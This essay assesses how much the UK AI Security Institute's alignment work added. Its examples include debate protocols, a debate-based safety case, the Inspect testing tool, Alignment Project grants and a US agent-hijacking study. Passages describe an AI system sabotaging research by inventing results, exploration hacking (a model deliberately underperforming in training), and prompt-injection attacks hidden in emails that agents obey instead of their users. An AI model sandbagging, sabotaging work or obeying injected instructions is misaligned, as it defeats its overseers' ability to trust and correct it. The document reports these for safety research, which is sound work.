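| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second often lets the Air Force drop a bad design before finishing it. If each month of delay costs $1 million, the best number of prototypes is three.

Scherer objects that Nelson ignored the option of trying designs one after another. If the Air Force builds a new prototype only when the last one disappoints, up to a maximum of three, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Parallel attempts therefore cost more but save time, which suits problems where delay does serious harm. During the Second World War, the American government backed five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, at an expected cost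 of about $100 million each, and took four of them into production. Experts' ranking of the methods changed several times along the way. If alignment researchers also face a deadline, as AISI's directors fear, trying one approach at a time is risky.

If n teams work independently and each has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each team has an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36 per cent with two teams and 67 per cent with five. The fifth team adds only about 8 percentage points, because the other four may already have succeeded. If the fifth is a government team with a 10 per cent chance, it adds about 4. That could still be worth a lot of money if the problem is important enough. But *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* warns that competing firms can duplicate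 one another's work far more than uncertainty about each team's success justifies.

The formula also assumes that the teams fail for unrelated reasons. Alignment teams read the same papers and often share assumptions, for instance that a model's written reasoning shows what it is really doing. Suppose all the teams rely on one assumption that has a 40 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, each team has a 50 per cent chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each team still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but extra teams now help much less:

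| Teams | Chance of at least one success if independent | Chance if all share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 30% |
| 3 | 49% | 35% |
| 4 | 59% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 67% | 38.8% |

The chance in the last column can never exceed 40 per cent, however many teams there are. The fifth team adds only 1.25 percentage points. If it were replaced by a weaker team that had just a 10 per cent chance of success but didn't rely on the shared assumption, that team would add 6.25 points, five times as much. A government team that is worse than the companies' teams can therefore be a better investment than one more team like theirs, provided it really doesn't rely on the same assumption.

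### Why competing teams choose similar projects

Competing research teams, left to themselves, tend to choose projects that are too similar. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, trace this to rewards that go mostly to the winner, such as patents for companies and credit for scientists. Each team wants to be the one that solves a problem, although society benefits equally whichever team does. Dasgupta and Maskin set aside independent confirmation of a discovery, which they call "a different matter altogether".

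In a simple version of their argument, two equally good teams compete for a prize equal to the full value of the discovery, V. If both succeed, each has an even chance of getting the prize. If one team switches to a less similar project with the same chance of success, the probability that both succeed falls by δ, and the probability that at least one succeeds rises by δ. Society can expect to gain Vδ, but the team that switched can expect only half of that. The other half goes to its rival, which also becomes less likely to succeed and still lose the prize.

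If V is £100 million and δ is 10 per cent, society gains £10 million and the team that switches gains £5 million. If the less familiar project costs an extra £7 million, the team will stay where it is, even though switching would make society £3 million better off.

AI agents may make duplication worse. In the August study, 98 per cent of the methods that agents proposed for reducing sycophancy used one published technique, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 per cent used the same family of training methods. A company that runs a thousand copies of Claude gets far fewer than a thousand independent attempts, and a government that rents the same model will get much the same ideas.

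The agents' scores kept rising while the variety of their ideas stayed flat or fell slightly, so the similarity didn't obviously hurt them. But the literature already contained workable methods for these problems. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that another model judged sufficiently novel, the results matched or beat the usual ones on the main tests. In the separate audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. The human ideas were no more novel than the agents' ordinary ones, so hiring people instead of running agents doesn't guarantee variety.

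A government team has no product to sell, so it can work on an approach that the companies find unpromising. But its researchers still want credit for discoveries, and many of AISI's researchers came from the leading companies and kept those companies' habits of thought. The mathematicians from outside the field whom AISI funds through grants probably share fewer of those habits.

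## What government teams have produced and what would have existed without them

Britain's AISI has published most of its alignment team's work, so the four questions can be applied to actual projects. The team mainly worked on debate, a way of training AI systems on questions that people can't judge without help. It also wrote a safety argument based on debate, listed problems for others to solve and ran the Alignment Project grants. Another part of AISI built Inspect, the testing software.

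### How debate works

Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, and training rewards whichever the judge prefers. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, so both systems learn to be honest.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a program. A second system claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function step by step. The second disputes a single step, which relies on a standard software library, and they end up disagreeing over which version of the library the company uses. A person can check that quickly without understanding the rest of the code.

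In 2018 Irving and his colleagues proved that a judge with little time could settle extremely complex questions this way if both debaters had unlimited computing power. Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, then tested debate with people arguing about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Irving recalled on the 80,000 Hours podcast that she fixed several flaws in the rules before getting stuck on one. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side could find. The honest debater could say only that something must be wrong somewhere, which sounded weak. Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

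In November 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, all then at Google DeepMind, published a version of debate that avoids the problem. The debater has to write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to check any part of it. In the software example, that means documenting how and why every piece of the code works. This closes the loophole but uses up much of the time that debate was supposed to save.

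### The prover-estimator protocol

The same three researchers published another solution in June 2025, after Irving had moved to AISI. It gives the debaters different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and divides its argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
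4. They repeat the process on that claim until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge.

Under the old rules, the honest debater had to find the mistake in the argument, but now the prover has to find a mistake in the estimator's probabilities. Suppose an argument has 100 steps that must all be true, and one is false, but neither debater can tell which. The estimator can give each step a 99 per cent chance of being true. Those probabilities are compatible with one false step, so the argument fails, and the prover can't point to a step where 99 per cent is unreasonable.

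However, a prover with 100 correct steps can lose in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest prover can win only when its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones. This is safe, but the protocol won't be very useful if many important questions have only unstable arguments, and nobody knows how many do.

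The first version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly. Lijie Chen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin found and fixed the error, and are now co-authors of the paper. In October 2026 they and Brown-Cohen published a stronger protocol without anyone from AISI. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the first debater states whether each smaller claim is true. The second debater can win immediately by showing that the argument is too sensitive to a few errors. Otherwise it picks one claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that claim.

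For example, suppose an AI system claims that most papers in a field support some result, and lists two-thirds of the field's papers as support. If most papers don't support it, at least a sixth of all the papers must be falsely listed, which is a quarter of the list. Checking one listed paper at random therefore has at least a one in four chance of finding a false entry. But if the system lists only 50 papers out of 99, one false entry is enough to reverse the conclusion. The second debater might have to check all 50 to find it, so the rules let it reject the argument instead.

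Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ, which is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If the rules allow a sensitivity of at most ρ at each level, and the debate goes d levels deep, then:

P(catching a wrong answer) ≥ 1 / ρᵈ

With ρ = 4 and three levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a wrong answer. About 190 debates, each needing one human judgement, would raise the chance to 95 per cent. If every claim had 99 smaller claims beneath it, checking every claim at the bottom level would take almost a million judgements.

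The new protocol also gives better guarantees, because honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. The 2025 protocol catches wrong answers on average over many questions, and the estimator's best strategy depends on how the prover behaves.

### Would debate research have continued without AISI?

Developing the 2025 protocol didn't require secret information, legal powers or an unreleased model. Two of its first three authors worked at Google DeepMind throughout, and Irving had been working on debate since his time at OpenAI. If he had stayed at DeepMind, the three would probably have published something similar at about the same time. DeepMind might have given him more urgent work, but it let the other two continue.

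AISI may have led to the result slightly sooner, but even that is uncertain. Li and colleagues' protocol handles the same class of problems as the 2025 protocol, so it also benefited from Irving's work. University researchers contributed to both papers, which shows that people outside government and the companies could do this research once they were interested in it.

There is little sign that anyone trains a major model this way yet. Li and colleagues mention a related method from 2025, in which one model criticises a mathematical proof and another criticises the criticism. This is a loose form of debate, without the estimator or the stability condition. Irving told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments, and that current models can't keep up an adversarial exchange for more than a couple of turns.

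### A safety case for debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, May 2025), four AISI researchers, two of whom also had posts outside government, worked out what else would have to be true for debate to make an AI system safe. They imagine a company that uses a slightly superhuman AI system for its own AI research. One copy advises staff but can't run code. Another runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger is that the system sabotages the research, for instance by inventing results.

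The company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When they play that well, they give wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Further training keeps this share small while the company uses the system.
4. The company can tolerate that many errors.

The fourth claim depends on how much damage the system can do before training corrects it. If each decision can do harm of at most r, and the system makes k decisions before its next round of training, the total harm is at most r × k. Isolating the data centre keeps r small, and frequent training keeps k small. But if one decision could cause a catastrophe, a low error rate isn't enough.

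The first claim is also hard to establish, because a model might deliberately avoid strategies that training would reward, which researchers call exploration hacking. One possible test is to stop training the prover and continue training its opponent. If the prover's score barely falls, it probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues don't claim to have solved this, and they say nobody can yet make a strong case for a system's safety on this basis.

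Others were doing similar work. Joshua Clymer and three co-authors had set out the main types of AI safety case in March 2024, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes AISI's sketches as building directly on that work. In April 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind described, under a different name, the kind of argument that Buhl and colleagues use. Buhl and colleagues call their paper the first detailed sketch of a safety case for alignment. They may be right, but someone else could probably have written one within a year.

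*Clear, Compelling Arguments* also criticises the whole approach. In industries such as aviation, engineers use a safety case to reduce risks throughout a system's life, while the AI versions mostly try to justify a system after it is built. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to some others, because that sketch is mainly about how to train a system and also covers its use.

AISI researchers also helped write a sketch for AI control, which relies on monitoring and restrictions. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls that no developer had such measures when AISI began this research, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have since started monitoring their agents. The timing alone doesn't show who persuaded the companies, because Redwood Research also works with them and published the best-known early paper on control in December 2023.

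### Whether outsiders took up the open problems

In its alignment agenda, UK AISI listed seven problems for experimenters and seven for theorists. One was to find out whether obfuscated arguments appear in debates between real AI systems. Another was to design a debate that still works when human judges are consistently wrong about some questions and nobody knows which ones. The team thought there was already enough work for ten times as many alignment theorists.

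The clearest response to the agenda concerns its proposal to look for ways of relaxing the stability condition. Li and colleagues proved that this is impossible if a protocol can learn about human judgement only by asking people questions, so researchers who want to do better now know to drop that assumption. Chen, Li and Xun corrected AISI's theorem and then improved the method, which is a good example of public research leading to more research. However, the published paper may have prompted their work, and they might have done it without the agenda.

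AISI also didn't discover most of these problems. Its agenda says the problems in the debate sketch aren't new, and it refers readers to a separate list by the Alignment Research Center. The team's contribution was to explain how the problems fit together, so that a mathematician could work on one without learning the whole field. One commenter on the agenda didn't expect debate to work but thought many of the problems would be useful anyway.

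### Inspect

AISI released Inspect as free software in May 2024. Researchers use it to build tests from a dataset of questions or tasks, a solver that determines how the model works on them, and a scorer that marks the results. The solver can be a single instruction or an agent that uses tools. Inspect can run agents inside isolated software containers, and it records each step. Another team can then repeat the test on a different model without rewriting it.

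EleutherAI, an open research group, already had widely used testing software, and OpenAI released its own, Evals, in March 2023. METR built Vivaria, a system for testing agents, but later began using Inspect, as other groups do.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) seems to have added one shared tool, Inspect, where there would otherwise have been several incompatible ones. A government may have an advantage here, because a company might not want to depend on a competitor's software. A nonprofit could have been just as neutral, but METR, which is a nonprofit, gave up its own tool in favour of Inspect, which suggests that AISI did the job well. Inspect saves time for people who do alignment experiments, though it isn't alignment research itself.

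### The first round of the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project was the team's main way of getting other people to work on its problems. It opened in July 2025 with about £15 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13 applications. The average grant was around £450,000. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

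Shortlisted applicants also got help from AISI's staff. UK AISI's guidance for applicants allowed each of them four weeks to improve their proposal with a "research sponsor". AISI planned to announce decisions in November 2025, but the public announcement came in February 2026.

AISI wanted newcomers. In its call for applications, UK AISI said the work would need people from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before". It doesn't seem to have published a count of how many grantees fit that description. The three projects in its announcement suggest a mixture:

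- Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are economists who study how rules and information affect people's choices. They want to apply this to AI systems, including what happens when a system can be made to forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. With ordinary methods, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on.
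- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Its designers try to keep the checking part from having goals of its own.

The economists look like newcomers. Silverstein is a theoretical physicist who had already helped develop the training method, so the grant mostly pays to test it at a larger scale and for a new purpose. LawZero was created to make AI safer and had raised about $30 million from donors by its launch in June 2025, so it would almost certainly have done some of this work anyway. AISI chose these examples to illustrate the range of projects, so we can't use them to estimate the proportion of newcomers.

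Other grantees come from neighbouring fields. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a project by Benjamin Van Roy to model mathematically how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system. Another, led by the statistician John Duchi, studies what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Both researchers had already studied closely related questions, which makes it easier for them to start but harder to say whether they are new to alignment.

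LawZero's grant also raises a question about independence, because UK AISI lists Bengio among the fund's expert advisers. The advisers guide the programme's direction, while reviewers and a moderation board assess the proposals, so he may have had no part in the decision. AISI could easily remove the doubt by publishing its rules on advisers' own applications.

It is too early to judge the grants by their results. AISI's announcement describes what the grantees plan to do, and most of them have had less than a year. Once papers appear, somebody will still have to find out whether the grantees would have written them without the grant. AISI could have asked about this at the start. For its smaller Challenge Fund, UK AISI asks in *Grants* for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". That is almost exactly a test of additionality, although applicants have an obvious reason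 to say they meet it. By contrast, AISI assessed the first applications to the Alignment Project for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the quality of the team.

### What the money added

The Alignment Project is large for its field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the biggest charitable funder of this research and also Transformer's main funder, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. The Alignment Project's £27 million is roughly three times as much. But in February 2025, five months before the British fund opened, Open Philanthropy had invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. Some of AISI's grantees could probably have got funding there.

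Company money allowed the fund to support more projects. OpenAI's £5.6 million, enough for about 12 average grants, made up nearly half of the £12 million that AISI added in February 2026. According to *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, on the news aggregator Particle.news, OpenAI said its contribution would affect how many approved teams got money, not which ones. If so, the money paid for the proposals that came closest to missing out.

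OpenAI had already offered $10 million in alignment grants of its own in December 2023. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists 11 grantees who received more than $5 million in total, including Apollo Research for work on detecting agents that scheme. So companies will pay outsiders to do safety research without a government's help. AISI saved them the work of assessing 800 applications. It also kept them from choosing the projects, which should make the results more credible.

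The fund may not last long enough to keep newcomers in the field. An economist, for example, may go back to her old subject after one alignment project if nobody pays for a second. In February 2026 Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reported that a second round would open that summer, and in March UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still told applicants to expect it. By August AISI said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it planned other academic grants. It gave no reason. In the meantime, several members of the team that had run the fund had left for Resolution.

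### American and Canadian work

The closest American equivalent to the Alignment Project began two years earlier. In 2023 the National Science Foundation, the government agency that funds much of the country's academic research, set up a $20 million programme for research on safe AI systems, called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, partly with money from the charity Open Philanthropy.

The US AI Safety Institute's best-known published work on whether AI systems follow their users' intentions is a January 2025 study of agent hijacking. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent obeys them instead of its user. The institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks created mainly by researchers at ETH Zurich. The strongest existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time. New attacks, which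 the institute developed with help from British government testers, raised this to 81 per cent.

The study was useful because a developer that tested only against old attacks would have been badly misled. But a university could have done the same study, since the model was commercially available and AgentDojo was free. It was also an evaluation, whereas the TrojAI programme paid for new detection methods.

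Canada has mostly supported alignment research through other organisations. Its AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research are among the Alignment Project's backers. The money went into a common fund, so nobody can separate what Canada added from what Britain added.

### The projects against the four questions

In this table, D marks an answer that public documents support and J marks a judgement.

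| Work | State input it needed | Who else could have done it | When | Cost to other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-estimator debate | None (J) | Google DeepMind, which published similar work in 2023 (D) | At about the same time (J) | Small, as Irving might have done the same work at DeepMind (J) |
| Debate safety case | None (J) | Clymer and his co-authors, or Google DeepMind (J) | Within a year (J) | Small (J) |
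| Lists of open problems | None (J) | The Alignment Research Center, which has its own list (D) | Partly available already (D) | Small (J) |
| Inspect | None (J) | EleutherAI, OpenAI and METR, which built similar tools (D) | Less unified versions already existed or soon would have (J) | Probably saved others time (J) |
| Alignment Project | None for the money, but a government helped to bring in other governments (J) | Open Philanthropy and the AI Safety Fund, which give similar grants (D) | Some projects at once, others perhaps never (J) | AISI staff time on 101 shortlisted proposals (D) |
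| US hijacking study | None (J) | ETH Zurich, whose researchers helped to build the test (D) | Within months (J) | Small (J) |

All six overlap with work by others, and none clearly depended on something only a state has. Inspect and the Alignment Project probably added the most. Several groups adopted Inspect instead of maintaining their own tools, and the Alignment Project's grants brought in at least a few researchers who might otherwise have stayed in economics or physics. The work on debate probably added less, because the same people were already working on it at a company.

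Government knowledge and access mattered more in work further from alignment. The nuclear classifier needed classified knowledge, and AISI's tests of unreleased models depended on access that companies give to very few others. Irving recalls that in his first days at AISI in 2024, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, in which AI companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. An outside expert could have checked it, but Irving was already in government while the text was being negotiated.

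This comparison's main weakness is that it covers only published work, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't publish all its methods and objectives. A study that uses intelligence or a company's confidential records may never be published, whereas a proof about debate is easy to publish because it contains no secrets. The published record therefore probably makes AISI look less dependent on its position in government than it is. Somebody with access to the unpublished work, such as the National Audit Office, which examines how British departments spend their money, could ask the same four questions about it.
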